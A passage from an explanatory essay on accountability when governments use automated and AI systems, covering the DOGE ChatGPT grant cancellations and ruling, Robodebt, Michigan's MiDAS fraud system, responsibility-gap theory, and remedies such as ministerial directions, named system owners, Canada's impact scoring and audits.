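Other answers were consistent in a more troubling way. ChatGPT flagged a discussion series about Chinese American veterans, but not a program in which veterans and West Texans would discuss war literature. It also flagged a documentary on the Colfax Massacre of 1873, in which a white mob killed Black Americans, because the event had affected Black civil rights. Fox agreed with that answer when lawyers questioned him, saying the film was "focused on a singular race".

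### Who made the decision

Fox combined ChatGPT's answers with the staff's ratings to make a list of 1,057 "DEI" grants. He usually counted a grant as a yes if the staff had marked it as even a low risk. McDonald received the list without being told that ChatGPT had written many of the reasons.

On 31 March Fox told McDonald there was "pressure from the top". Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had applied no such pressure and that the message was a tactic to speed things up. On the morning of 1 April, McDonald objected to canceling grants where the stated reason showed no connection with DEI, but he also wrote to Fox that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation.

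Fox sent the notices himself, from an email address outside the endowment's usual system. They carried McDonald's typed signature, which McDonald had allowed him to use. In the lawsuit, McDonald maintained that he had made the final decisions, but McMahon concluded from the emails that DOGE had made them, which means the signature would have misled recipients about who was responsible.

For most grants, a "no" from ChatGPT would probably have changed the stated reason for cancellation without saving the money. DOGE canceled 1,477 grants and spared about 40. Roughly 420 of the canceled grants were not on the DEI list, and DOGE ended them because they dated from the Biden administration and did not seem to fit the new one's priorities. No grant on the DEI list could be spared, but DOGE spared only about 9 percent of the others (40 of roughly 460).

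### The ruling

On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled the cancellations unlawful for three reasons. The cancellations violated the First Amendment by punishing recipients for their viewpoints and their association with the previous administration. They violated the right to equal protection by singling out grants by race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics. And Congress had given power over these grants to the endowment's chair, not to DOGE.

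The government argued that a new administration may choose its own priorities and need not pay for every kind of speech. McMahon accepted this for future grants, within limits set by Congress and the Constitution. But DOGE had withdrawn money already awarded, and it had treated work on the cultures of minority and tribal communities as a reason to cancel grants, even though supporting that work was one of the purposes Congress had given the endowment.

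The government also argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any discrimination. McMahon firmly rejected this because officials had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers, which made the answers the government's own. Fox called them an "intermediary step", but the government could not name one grant that he had kept after reading ChatGPT's reason and disagreeing with it. Asking for such an example is a useful way to check whether a reviewer is doing anything, and would also help settle whether an AI output is a principal basis for a decision.

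McMahon wrote that it did not matter whether the labels were coherent, because officials had set out to eliminate ideas they disliked, so a more accurate chatbot would not have changed her ruling. She permanently barred the government from enforcing the cancellations, and the endowment has begun to restore the grants, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026).

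For the grants that staff had rated "not applicable", Fox set the working meaning of DEI when he typed his question and accepted the answers. He and Cavanaugh could have stopped at any point, and a few hours reading the applications would have exposed many of the mistakes. McDonald had the legal authority to refuse and could have withheld his name. He might have lost his job, and Fox might have sent the notices anyway, but a refusal would have shown at the time who was responsible. The staff had little chance to object. The endowment's chief information officer told one recipient that he and his colleagues "didn't realize it was happening".

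### Why the two cases are hard to generalize from

A clear definition from the president might have protected some of the humanities grants. Clear definitions would have helped much less in Australia, where the law already specified how to count income and officials used another method. Robodebt is therefore weaker evidence about vague orders than it first appears. Australia's leaders were vague about how to find the savings, but the worst decision was to go ahead after lawyers had warned that the method was probably illegal.

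The errors also differed in kind. Robodebt's averaging always gave the same result for the same pay, so a critic with a calculator could show exactly why a debt was false. Nobody can look up the definition of DEI that ChatGPT applied, and ChatGPT might have answered differently if Fox had asked again. But Fox saved a reason for each grant in a spreadsheet, which let the plaintiffs quote the worst reasons in court, whereas many Robodebt victims got a figure with no usable explanation of where it came from.

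The time available for objections also mattered. Robodebt ran for almost five years, long enough for staff, a tribunal and an ombudsman to raise concerns, but officials continued the scheme despite them. DOGE took only 22 days from its first meeting with the endowment's leaders to the last notices, so almost nobody had time to object. A slower process would have helped only if someone with the power to stop it had been willing to listen.

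Both cases involve misconduct as well as unclear instructions. Withnell and Wilson misled other officials, and Fox invented pressure from above. The same orders might have done much less damage with more honest people in those jobs. Two cases cannot show how much of the harm came from the orders rather than the people.

Researchers also cannot use these two cases to estimate how often automated decisions go wrong. The cases are well known because they failed badly and because courts and investigators forced officials to explain themselves. Even then, the US government first gave the court only 27 documents, none of which mentioned ChatGPT, and produced about 3,700 more after McMahon ordered it to complete the record. A tool that sorts mail correctly does not prompt a royal commission, and many of the uses in the American inventory are far less consequential than a debt notice or a canceled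 grant. To estimate how often vague orders lead to harm, researchers would have to pick systems from that list at random, including the routine and successful ones, and trace each in the same detail.

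## Why no one may be answerable when a system fails

The notices that canceled the humanities grants carried Michael McDonald's name, but a judge concluded that two other men had made the decisions. Most people harmed by a government system never get such an inquiry. Even a thorough one may find that a dozen officials each contributed a little to the harm and that none deserves all the blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, meaning that no one can fairly or practically be held responsible for the harm.

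### What accountability requires

Under the definition Bovens gives in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), accountability requires an identifiable actor, a "forum" that questions and judges the actor (such as a court, a parliament or an auditor), a duty to explain, and possible consequences. It fails if any one of these is missing.

Bovens included consequences in his definition of accountability because without them an official is only supplying information. The consequences can be informal. Many ombudsmen cannot punish anyone, for example, but they can expose a failure and leave parliament to put pressure on the minister. Bovens also argued that transparency alone is not accountability, since publishing facts does not oblige any particular body to examine them. By that standard, an agency does not account for its AI systems just by listing them in an inventory.

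The table applies these four requirements to the American chain.

| Who acts | Whom they answer to | Weakest part | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political leader | Voters and the legislature | Actor | The leader can say that somebody else chose the task and the error rate |
| OMB | The president | Body | The president ordered faster adoption and may not ask about safety |
| Chief AI Officer | OMB | Duty to explain | The officer must justify a waiver, but an agency can rate a system "not high-impact" without giving a reason |
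| Vendor | The contracting officer | Consequences | GSA's clause caps what the vendor owes for removing a failed system, and claimants get none of it |
| Official who accepts the risk | The agency head | Consequences | Without an agreed error limit, it is hard to show that the official judged badly |
| Caseworker | A supervisor or an appeals body | None | Her name is on the file |

Some actors also answer to several bodies that want different things, which Bovens called the problem of many eyes. The White House might praise a benefits agency for launching a tool in six weeks, and a court might later condemn the agency for the same decision. An official will probably pay more attention to the White House if they expect to hear from it every month and may never hear from the court.

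### Many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political scientist Dennis Thompson wrote that so many officials contribute to a government decision that outsiders struggle to say who is responsible for it. He called this the problem of many hands. Staff turnover makes the problem worse. Bovens observed that officials often leave before anyone can see that their ideas did not work, so an agency's conduct can result from "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions".

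The philosopher Ibo van de Poel and colleagues made the idea more precise in *The Problem of Many Hands* (2012). They argue that a person is responsible for a harm only if they were capable of acting responsibly, helped cause the harm, could have known about it, acted freely and did something wrong. The problem arises when a group is responsible for a harm but no member meets all these conditions. Suppose a tester knows that a fraud tool makes many mistakes but has no say in how the agency will use it. A manager decides to stop payments based on its results after a colleague assures him that it passed its tests. No individual had both the knowledge and the power to prevent the harm, though the agency as a whole did.

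Thompson did not think this excused everyone. He wanted to judge officials by what each had done and known, and he rejected the excuse that somebody else would have done the same. The tester could have put her concerns in writing, and the manager could have asked to see the results. Each may deserve some blame, though perhaps much less than seems right given the harm.

Bovens set out four ways to assign responsibility when many people contributed to a failure. A court can hold the whole organization liable, which avoids having to identify the individuals at fault. A parliament can make the minister answer for everything, although the minister may have known nothing. Whoever is judging the failure could also hold every member of the organization responsible, which is usually unfair, or judge each official by their own contribution, which is the fairest method but needs the most evidence.

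Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, describe a bargain in which civil servants give up some discretion and in return carry little blame for actions that comply with the rules. The bargain works if the rules specify what to do and an elected politician is answerable for those rules. A vague AI mandate undermines the bargain because officials must make important choices themselves but may still expect the protection due to someone following orders.

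### A vote that approves what every voter opposes

A group can reach a decision that every member thinks is wrong. Suppose an agency may run a system only if it is accurate, lawful and adequately supervised, and three reviewers vote on each condition.

| | Accurate? | Lawful? | Supervised? | Should it run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
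| Reviewer C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Suppose three reviewers vote on whether a system meets each of three conditions for deployment, and each reviewer thinks a different condition is unmet. Every condition passes by two votes to one, so an agency that counts votes on the conditions will deploy the system. If the agency had asked the reviewers whether to deploy it, all three would have said no. If the deployed system harms someone, each reviewer can truthfully say they thought it should not run.

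The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002) that this problem is not limited to majority voting. No rule can guarantee a complete and consistent set of answers if it must work for any consistent set of opinions, give every reviewer equal weight, and settle each question by the same method from the votes on that question alone. An agency has to give up at least one of these properties, for example by voting only on whether to deploy.

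Suppose each reviewer judges each condition correctly 80 percent of the time, independently of the others. If a system meets all three conditions, counting votes by condition approves it 72 percent of the time, while a single vote on deployment approves it 52 percent of the time. If a system fails exactly one condition, counting by condition still approves it about 8 percent of the time, compared with about 4 percent for a single vote. Counting by condition approves more of the good systems, but also nearly twice as many of those that fail one condition. An agency could reasonably choose either method, but whoever chooses should know that they are also deciding how much risk to accept.

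Pettit has argued that in such cases the group can be responsible even if its members are not. That helps a court make the agency pay, but a supervisor still does not know whose conduct to correct. Whoever wrote the voting rule is a candidate, but that person may have left years ago and never thought about this case.

The same thing can happen without a vote if testers certify a system's accuracy, lawyers its legality and a program office its supervision. Vought's memorandum partly guards against this by requiring one official to accept the remaining risk of a high-impact system. This requirement helps if the official considers the whole system and knows about the doubts behind each certificate.

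### Whether learning systems create a new gap

Long before AI, governments faced the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that learning machines add a further problem. We can fairly blame people only for what they could foresee and control, but a machine that learns from experience may act on rules that its makers did not write and its operators cannot predict. In that case, no one can fairly be blamed, because the machine can't be held responsible either.

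A common reply is that people can be responsible for using something they know to be unpredictable. Tests may show an official that a tool will wrongly flag about 2 percent of claimants, even if she can't tell which ones. She is then responsible for accepting that rate, just as a manager is responsible for setting a speed limit on a factory floor without knowing who will be hurt. Matthias's argument is stronger for failures that careful testing would not have revealed, such as a chatbot that starts to mishandle one type of claim when applicants change their wording. Even then, officials who had no plan to watch for new errors would bear some responsibility.

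Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), argued that the debate had mixed up several problems. If an AI tool contributes to a wrongful denial of benefits, any of these could occur:

- a culpability gap, if nobody deserves blame for the denial
- a moral accountability gap, if the caseworker cannot explain her own decision because she does not understand the tool's advice
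- a public accountability gap, if the agency cannot explain the denial to the claimant or to the public
- an active responsibility gap, if the designers and managers did not see it as their job to prevent such denials, or lacked the means

Philosophers focus most on culpability, but an agency can fix the other three without settling who deserves blame. It can train the caseworker, keep better records and assign someone to look for errors.

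Some scholars doubt that AI creates a special responsibility gap. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), argued that holding someone responsible covers several practices, such as demanding reasons, criticizing character and imposing sanctions, and that when one does not fit a case, others usually do. Peter Königs, in *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), challenged those who believe in the gap to say exactly when it occurs and why it would be so bad. Societies already live with accidents for which nobody deserves blame, and an insurance fund can compensate the victims.

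Königs's point is persuasive for rare accidents with small, repairable losses. It is less persuasive for government decisions, because a claimant cannot take her business to another benefits agency. She has an interest in knowing why the state treated her as it did, even if she gets the money back.

Schmitz and Bryson argue that AI doesn't inevitably make responsibility disappear. In their view, an AI system can't be a moral agent in a bureaucracy because its operators can change how it responds or delete its memory, so punishment can't reliably deter it. They use the term "ethics sink" for a responsibility gap that people overlook because they mistakenly treat the machine as responsible. They argue that these sinks result from design decisions about the technology and the institution around it, so officials can design them out.

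They argue, in part, that staff can check whether a system works without understanding its inner workings. Their example is a tool that highlights disputed points in two documents, which a person can verify by reading both. That is true, but many government tools produce results that are harder to verify. A reviewer cannot tell whether someone intended to commit fraud just by comparing the tool's inputs with its outputs. The agency would have to investigate, which is often the work it bought the tool to avoid.

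### The person nearest the machine

Sometimes people do find someone to blame, but choose the wrong person or blame one person for too much. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of a system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In her account, the operator takes the blame for a failure despite having had little control over it, and this protects the technology and the organization behind it.

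After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver and found no basis for charging the company. The driver was at fault, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. But Uber had designed a job that required one person to watch a car that nearly always drove itself, and people are bad at staying alert in such jobs.

A caseworker who must approve hundreds of AI recommendations is the easiest person in the chain to question, and the agency can truthfully say that she had the final decision. But if the agency also set a quota that made careful review impossible, disciplining her would leave the quota in place for her replacement. She can still deserve blame, for instance if she approved a denial without opening a file she had time to read.

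### How Michigan accused people by computer

Michigan's automated system for finding unemployment fraud is a good test of these theories because claimants sued almost everyone involved. The state introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) lists its aims as improving efficiency, reducing fraud and raising revenue. The agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and an auditor had found that it might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments.

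A dissenting judge described the process in a 2023 federal appeal, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute* (FindLaw). An investigation often began when MiDAS compared someone's benefits with their earnings for the quarter. It spread those earnings evenly over 13 weeks, the same kind of mistake as in Robodebt. If a woman drew benefits in January and earned $1,300 in a new job in March, MiDAS counted $100 of it as earnings for each week of January.

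MiDAS then sent her a questionnaire that did not contain the word "fraud". It asked why she believed she was entitled to benefits and offered eight answers. If she chose "I needed the money", or did not reply within ten days, MiDAS determined that she had committed fraud. Most of these determinations were against people who had not replied. Because MiDAS searched six years of old claims and used the addresses on file, many letters went to people who had moved or stopped claiming years before.

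The agency demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of four times that amount and interest of 1 percent a month. In the judge's example, $400 in benefits became a debt of $3,232 after four years. When people called the number on the letter for an explanation, staff left more than 90 percent of the calls unanswered.

The best-known error rate, 93 percent, comes from a state review of some of the 53,633 cases that the system had flagged (Michigan Public, *State review*, 2016). The agency later reviewed a larger set of cases in which nobody had appealed, and reversed 85 percent of the 40,195 fraud findings that the computer had made alone (MIRS News Service, 2017). The 85 percent figure is more reliable because it covers many more cases, though it leaves out everyone who appealed.

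Fraud determinations with some staff involvement were also often wrong. In an interim count, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had reviewed 14,454 of them and reversed 47.5 percent (*Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017). In 72 percent of those reversals, the agency had averaged wages. Staff may have caught some of the computer's mistakes, or they may have handled easier cases, but their involvement did not fix a method that gave them the wrong earnings.

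### Who built it and who objected

The 2021 ruling in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes in unusual detail how many people were involved. Clay Tierney led the modernization project. A team under Susan Easton drafted the forms, which then went to the legal department, to the policy chief Stephen Geskey and finally to the agency's director. Easton could not remember whether anyone had discussed if the forms gave people a fair chance to defend themselves.

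Geskey, a lawyer, testified that he had advised against letting the software use decision trees to make fraud findings and that nobody took his advice. He also said he had not reviewed whether averaging people's income was legal. It is unclear from the record whether he warned Sharon Moffett-Massey, who became director in April 2014, or her predecessor. MiDAS was mostly in place by the time she arrived. She said she was unaware of any "issues" with it and that "it did what we thought it was to do".

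The staff who collected the debts had less power. Debra Singleton, who ran their unit, could not stop a collection. If callers disputed the fraud finding itself, her staff told them to hang up and call customer service. Another unit prepared files to contest claimants' bankruptcies without checking whether the fraud findings were correct.

Two contractors played large parts. CSG Government Solutions managed the project, and the state relied on its expertise to write the request for bids. The request called for a system that could decide all types of issue "without staff intervention". CSG recommended averaging earnings when there was no better information. It also recommended stating clearly on the questionnaire that the inquiry concerned fraud, but the agency did not do so. FAST Enterprises built the software and argued that it had followed the agency's directions in good faith.

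The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum had predicted much of this in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), which identified four barriers to accountability in computing: many hands, a habit of treating bugs as nobody's fault, blaming the computer, and companies that own software but disclaim liability for it. Three of them appeared in Michigan. Bugs mattered less, because the worst rules worked as intended. FAST argued that it could not be liable because MiDAS was not a "person" under the civil rights law. The trial judge rejected this as an attempt to shift blame onto the computer, quoting an earlier appeals ruling in the case: "MiDAS did not create itself". Both contractors said the agency was the real cause of the harm.

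### What the lawsuits achieved

Claimants sued three contractors and 19 members of the agency's staff in federal court, and sued the agency itself in state court.

In the federal case, the trial judge would not let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone affected, because it mattered whether each person had received the letters. He also dismissed officials who had not approved the policies or forms. That left Moffett-Massey and Geskey, and in June 2023 the appeals court ruled that both had qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a right already clearly established in law.

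The majority agreed that MiDAS was hard to defend, but the state had not cut off ongoing benefits to the four remaining plaintiffs. It took their money months or years after sending notices that offered an appeal, and the judges knew of no earlier case that clearly made such notices illegal. The plaintiffs also offered no evidence linking the two supervisors to the undelivered mail, so the court would not deny them immunity over it. The dissenting judge would have let a jury decide what the two supervisors were responsible for.

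The majority insisted that it would have ruled the same way if people had done the work instead of a computer. But this kind of immunity probably protects officials more when a system is new, because fewer courts have ruled on similar systems.

In 2021 the trial judge found enough evidence for the claims against the contractors, CSG and FAST, to continue. He pointed out that Michigan law had required the agency's representatives to examine claims, so FAST could not argue that the law had allowed a computer to decide them. The contractors settled in January 2024 and the plaintiffs dropped the suit (Muyskens, 2024, *Contractors Settle Unemployment Fraud Algorithm Lawsuit*), so no jury divided the blame between the agency and the companies.

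The case against the agency eventually succeeded. One plaintiff, Grant Bauserman, had received a demand for $19,910. He protested in time, but the state still took his tax refund, then admitted he owed nothing and returned it. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), four of the Michigan Supreme Court's seven justices held that people can claim damages from the state for this kind of constitutional violation. They also held that the state can be liable for its staff's actions, whether or not the staff were following official policy, so claimants did not need to identify the official responsible. Two of the three dissenters argued that only the legislature may create such a right to damages.

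The state agreed to pay $20 million to about 3,200 people, and a judge approved the settlement in January 2024 (Bridge Michigan, 2024). That averages $6,250 each before legal fees. An earlier ruling had excluded anyone from whom the state first took money before 9 March 2015 (State of Michigan, 2022). Carr puts the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000, so roughly 8 percent of them shared in the settlement. The agency had separately announced $20.8 million in refunds in 2017, but a refund does not compensate someone for losing a home to foreclosure or going bankrupt.

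The public ultimately funded the state's payments. In January 2017, the state moved Moffett-Massey from her post to "special projects", according to the Associated Press (2017). The dissenting judge noted that the agency's operating fund grew by $152 million while MiDAS was deciding cases. Some of that growth may have been legitimate, but an agency has little reason to look for mistakes when it gains money from penalties and pays for its mistakes a decade later.

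### Blame, liability and explanation

Matthias's theory does not explain what went wrong in Michigan. MiDAS followed fixed rules, and anyone who read them could have predicted that people who had moved house would miss the letter and be found guilty of fraud for not replying. Several people had the knowledge or the authority to object, so they can be blamed, even if the blame is hard to divide fairly. The gap was mostly in legal liability, so a court could spare officials from paying damages without finding that they had behaved well.

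Michigan had removed the caseworker who would normally have taken the blame for the system's errors, so it did not have much of a "moral crumple zone" (a person blamed for failures they had little power to prevent). The claimants suffered instead. Since August 2015, only trained staff have made fraud findings. This is a real improvement if they have time to investigate, but otherwise the agency can blame them for future errors.

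The state failed first in its duty to explain. Carr reports that neither the agency nor the state could produce evidence for the accusations when claimants challenged them. People who appealed arrived at hearings without knowing what they had to disprove, because MiDAS was not accessible there and no paper copies existed. The state and its vendors have also refused to disclose the algorithms, according to the Sugar Law Center's *Michigan unemployment system designed to slow payments working all too well*.

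None of this was due to technical complexity. In its first letter, the agency could have said that it suspected fraud because it had spread $1,300 in earnings over 13 weeks, and the woman who started work in March could have answered with one payslip. If the software had used a learning model, the agency might not have been able to say exactly why it picked her, but it could still have told her which records were compared and what she needed to send.

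## Ways to close the responsibility gaps

A clearer letter would have helped Michigan's claimants defend themselves, but the agency would still have averaged their wages. Governments and researchers have proposed remedies for both problems. Some bind the leader who gives the order, some bind the officials who approve and run a system, and others help people it has harmed.

### Making a minister sign

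In Britain, the top official in each government department is also its "accounting officer", who answers personally to Parliament for how the department uses public money. HM Treasury's *Managing Public Money*, the official rulebook, sets four standards that the officer must apply:

- regularity: the spending has a legal basis and the necessary approvals
- propriety: it meets high standards of public conduct
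- value for money: it compares well with the alternatives, including doing nothing
- feasibility: the department can carry out the plan accurately, sustainably and on time

Suppose a minister wants an AI tool to start deciding emergency welfare payments by June, but testing will not finish until September. The accounting officer first looks for a version that meets the standards, such as a small trial. If the minister insists on June, the officer must ask for a formal written direction and name the standard that the plan fails. Once the minister signs, the officer carries out the plan and sends the papers to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee and the head of the National Audit Office. The government also publishes them unless it has a reason for secrecy.

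After that, the minister can't claim that somebody else accepted the risk. A direction is also much more specific than Hegseth's instruction to fear delay more than imperfect alignment, which covers every system and doesn't mention what is wrong with any of them.

An unsafe tool will often fail one of the four standards, even though safety is not among them. A tool that rejects many valid claims is inaccurate, so the plan fails on feasibility. An unlawful tool fails on regularity, and a minister's direction does not make it lawful. The hardest case is a lawful, cheap tool that works well for most people but badly for a small group. The officer could object on grounds of propriety or value for money, but a Treasury rule that expressly covered harm to the public would make the objection much easier.

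Cheap tools may also go unnoticed. The Treasury requires a written assessment only for projects in the government's major projects portfolio, and recommends one for other significant proposals that are novel and contentious. A free chatbot could change how a whole office works without anyone consulting the accounting officer.

The government's *Ministerial Directions* page lists no directions published from 2011 to 2014, but officials often requested them during the pandemic. The Institute for Government, a think tank, found that each one then attracted less attention than before, according to Civil Service World's *Ministerial directions shot up amid pandemic, analysis finds*. Issuing many directions on AI could have the same effect. Some directions also stay secret. Parallel Parliament's *Ministerial Powers* (2026) records that in March 2026 a Treasury minister would not tell Parliament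 whether there had been any confidential directions since July 2024. The Public Accounts Committee still receives the papers in such cases, but the public would probably learn little about directions on military AI.

The rule also depends on an official who knows about the problem and is willing to raise it. In Robodebt, the legal warning would have been a strong reason to ask for a direction, but Withnell misled the department that gave it.

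### Naming an owner for every system

A minister's signature shows who accepted the risk at the start, but someone has to monitor the system afterwards. Australia now requires its agencies to name that person under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025), in force since 15 December 2025. The same agency's *Standard for accountability* explains the job.

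Each AI use covered by the policy must have an "accountable use case owner". The owner carries out an impact assessment if the policy requires one, monitors the system and updates the assessment when necessary. The agency records the owner's name and email address in an internal register, which it shares with the Digital Transformation Agency every six months. A more senior "accountable official" is accountable for the agency's overall compliance and must report each new high-risk use.

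A register directly addresses the problem of many hands. Lawyers in Michigan had to question a project leader, a forms team, a policy chief and a director to find out who had decided what. A register would at least have shown them where to begin. According to the APS Academy, which trains Australian public servants, the impact assessment must also take place during the design phase, when changes are still easy to make.

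The owner does not have to be one person. Agencies may split the role between business and technology staff, change it over time and delegate the tasks. The Digital Transformation Agency recommends that they consider sharing it. Sharing makes sense for the work, because few people understand both the software and the benefits program. But it is a poor way to decide who answers for a failure, since the program manager may assume that the engineer checked the error rate while the engineer assumes the manager did. An agency could share the work and still require one person to sign off.

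A named owner could become a scapegoat. An owner can fairly be held responsible only if they can see the test results and stop the system. The standard requires owners of high-risk systems to be able to manage risks, but it does not expressly give them the power to switch a system off. The policy is also too new for anyone to know whether naming owners has made Australian systems safer.

### Canada's points system

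Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board Secretariat introduced in 2019, requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use software to make or support administrative decisions about people. Departments answer questions on topics such as the data, the algorithm and how easily they could reverse a wrong decision. Riskier answers earn more points, and the total, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the system's impact level and therefore which safeguards it needs.

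| Level | Score | Expected impact | Who may make the final decision | Who must approve the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none | The system | No special approval |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate | The system | No special approval |
| III | 51–75% | High | A person | The department's top official |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high | A person | The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

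A second set of questions gives points for measures that reduce risk, such as consulting experts or testing data for bias. If a department earns at least 80 percent of those points, it can take 15 percent off its risk score.

Suppose the risk questions are worth 150 points and the mitigation questions 50. A benefits tool gets 87 risk points, or 58 percent, which puts it in level III. If the department earns 40 mitigation points, the 80 percent needed for a 15 percent reduction, the risk score falls to about 74 points, or 49 percent. The tool then drops to level II and may decide claims without a person. With 39 mitigation points, it would have stayed in level III. The department fills in the form itself and can earn points for procedures it only plans to introduce, so it could be tempted to claim the extra point.

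Even so, outsiders can challenge the results of this method much more easily than American judgments about whether an output is a "principal basis" for a decision. If they disagree with a Canadian rating, they can point to the answer that seems wrong and recalculate the score. The Justice Department used a standard sentence for its 32 exempted systems, so there is no score to recalculate.

Departments publish few assessments, so outsiders can seldom check the answers. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) cites a count by researchers at Western University, who found public government assessments for only 4 percent of 303 automated tools, or about 12. This is not a compliance rate, because some of the 303 tools may not be subject to the directive.

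Adding up points can also hide a serious danger. A tool whose errors could lead to a few wrongful deportations might score low on most questions, so its total would understate how bad a mistake would be. One fix would be to put any system that can cause severe, irreversible harm in level III or above, whatever its total.

### Separating the promoter from the reviewer

A department that wants to launch a tool has a reason to give it a low risk score. Someone with no stake in the launch could check the score, but American Chief AI Officers are supposed to promote AI as well as police it. Australia has separated these jobs. According to its Department of Finance, most national government bodies had to appoint a Chief AI Officer by July 2026 to lead adoption, while the accountable officials kept responsibility for governance and oversight.

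The division is not complete, because an agency may choose its chief information officer as its accountable official, and that person may also be in charge of introducing new technology. Australia has therefore added a reviewer outside the agency, a government-wide AI Review Committee. Lucy Poole (2026), of the Digital Transformation Agency, described its first meeting in a July speech. The committee gives independent advice on the riskiest systems before they go live, but agencies do not have to follow it.

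Small agencies would probably gain most from such a committee. Langevin found large differences among American agencies' compliance plans. The General Services Administration sends waiver requests to a board of senior leaders as well as to its Chief AI Officer. The agency that supervises people on probation and parole in Washington, D.C., was still working out its procedures, although its decisions can affect whether someone stays out of prison. Some Chief AI Officers also hold an unrelated job and have few staff.

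An agency head could be allowed to overrule the reviewer of an AI tool, but only in writing and with published reasons. This would be a compromise between giving the reviewer a purely advisory role, which an agency in a hurry can ignore, and giving the reviewer a veto, which may be used too often. The head could still launch the tool quickly but would have to explain any later failure that the reviewer had predicted.

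### Records that keep their history

Reviewers and journalists also need to know what an agency used to say about a system. The American inventory makes this difficult because each annual release replaces the last. One example is ICE's Hurricane Score, which rated how likely immigrants were to evade the authorities. In 2024 Homeland Security listed false positives and bias as risks of the tool and reported a process for contesting its results. In 2025, without explaining the changes, the department listed only false positives, dropped country of origin from the demographic data the tool used, and said the law ruled out an appeal.

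Counting blank answers would not reveal this sort of loss. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of required answers about demographic data that agencies left blank fell from 57.6 to 34.5 percent, which looks like progress. But the number of entries that named any demographic variables fell from 65 to 36. Das and colleagues, who found both patterns, recommend four changes:

- Give each system a permanent identifier, keep old answers visible and publish a log of changes to the questions.
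- Explain every move into or out of the high-impact category, including who decided, on what evidence, and whether the system itself had changed.
- Distinguish an unanswered question from one that no longer applies, one that the agency will answer later and one that the law keeps secret.
- Describe human oversight in practical terms, such as how much time reviewers have, what evidence they see and whether they can reject an output.

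The second change would take little work. Of the systems that Das and colleagues could trace from 2024 to 2025, 44 left the top categories, so the whole federal government would have had to explain those 44 moves.

Canada's public register has similar gaps. It came out in November 2025 and lists 409 systems from 42 of the government's more than 200 organizations. About 86 percent of the systems are intended for public employees to use. *Bureaucratic Silences* found that the entries describe technical abilities and expected savings but seldom explain how staff are trained or should use their judgment. For example, a border agency tool that flags high-risk travelers and goods draws on 28 banks of personal data, the most of any system listed. The register has almost no information on how officers check the tool's flags.

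Canada plans a second version by the end of 2026. If it replaces the first without permanent identifiers, readers will have the same trouble following systems from year to year as they do in the United States.

### Auditors with access to the files

Better records help only if someone reads them and can demand answers. National audit offices can do both because they are independent of the departments they examine, can see internal documents, and report to the legislature.

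Their findings so far mostly concern basic management:

- The US Government Accountability Office found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 AI inventories it reviewed, as Das and colleagues note.
- Britain's National Audit Office surveyed 87 public bodies in autumn 2023. It reported in 2024 that 37 percent had deployed AI but only 21 percent had a strategy for it.
- Australia's national auditor found that the tax office had only partly effective arrangements for governing its AI, according to the law firm Mallesons.
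- In 2026 the auditor for New South Wales examined ten state agencies that make significant use of AI. Only half had a formal AI strategy, and some used AI that appeared in no inventory, as IDM's *NSW Agencies Cannot Say What AI They Run* reports.

The British and American figures are old for a fast-moving subject. Still, auditors in three countries and one Australian state found that agencies were using AI without the records or plans they needed to manage it.

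An agency could fix all of this and still run a tool that makes too many mistakes. Australia's national auditor plans to look at governance first while it learns to test the tools themselves. Some tests would need little technical skill. An auditor could pick 200 of a tool's decisions at random and have experienced caseworkers decide them again without seeing the original results. If they found ten errors, the estimated error rate would be 5 percent, plus or minus about three percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish a 5 percent error rate from a 15 percent one.

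Auditors usually investigate after the damage has started, and most can recommend changes but not order them. They also examine only a few subjects a year. Their reports have the most effect when a legislative committee calls the responsible official to a hearing, as Britain's Public Accounts Committee regularly does.

### Telling people, hearing them and paying them

Someone who has lost a benefit can't wait for an auditor to select her agency for review. She needs to know that software played a part, have a way to challenge the decision, and get her money back if the agency was wrong.

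American federal policy has moved backward on notice. The 2024 rules required agencies to tell people about certain uses of AI and let them opt out. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula et al., 2026) points out that the 2025 rules kept human oversight and appeals but dropped the notice and opt-out requirements. Without notice, people may not know that a tool was used, and so have little reason to appeal against it.

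A duty to give notice may also be unenforceable by the people it is meant to protect. Gaikwad and colleagues interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI council and studied 49 policy documents from 19 states. North Carolina tells its agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but the same policy states that it creates no enforceable right. If an agency fails to send the notice, its superiors may complain, but the person who should have received it has no claim under the policy. The state's 2026 plan does assign owners and dates for adding protections.

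Australia has had the strongest reason to act, but progress since Robodebt has been slow:

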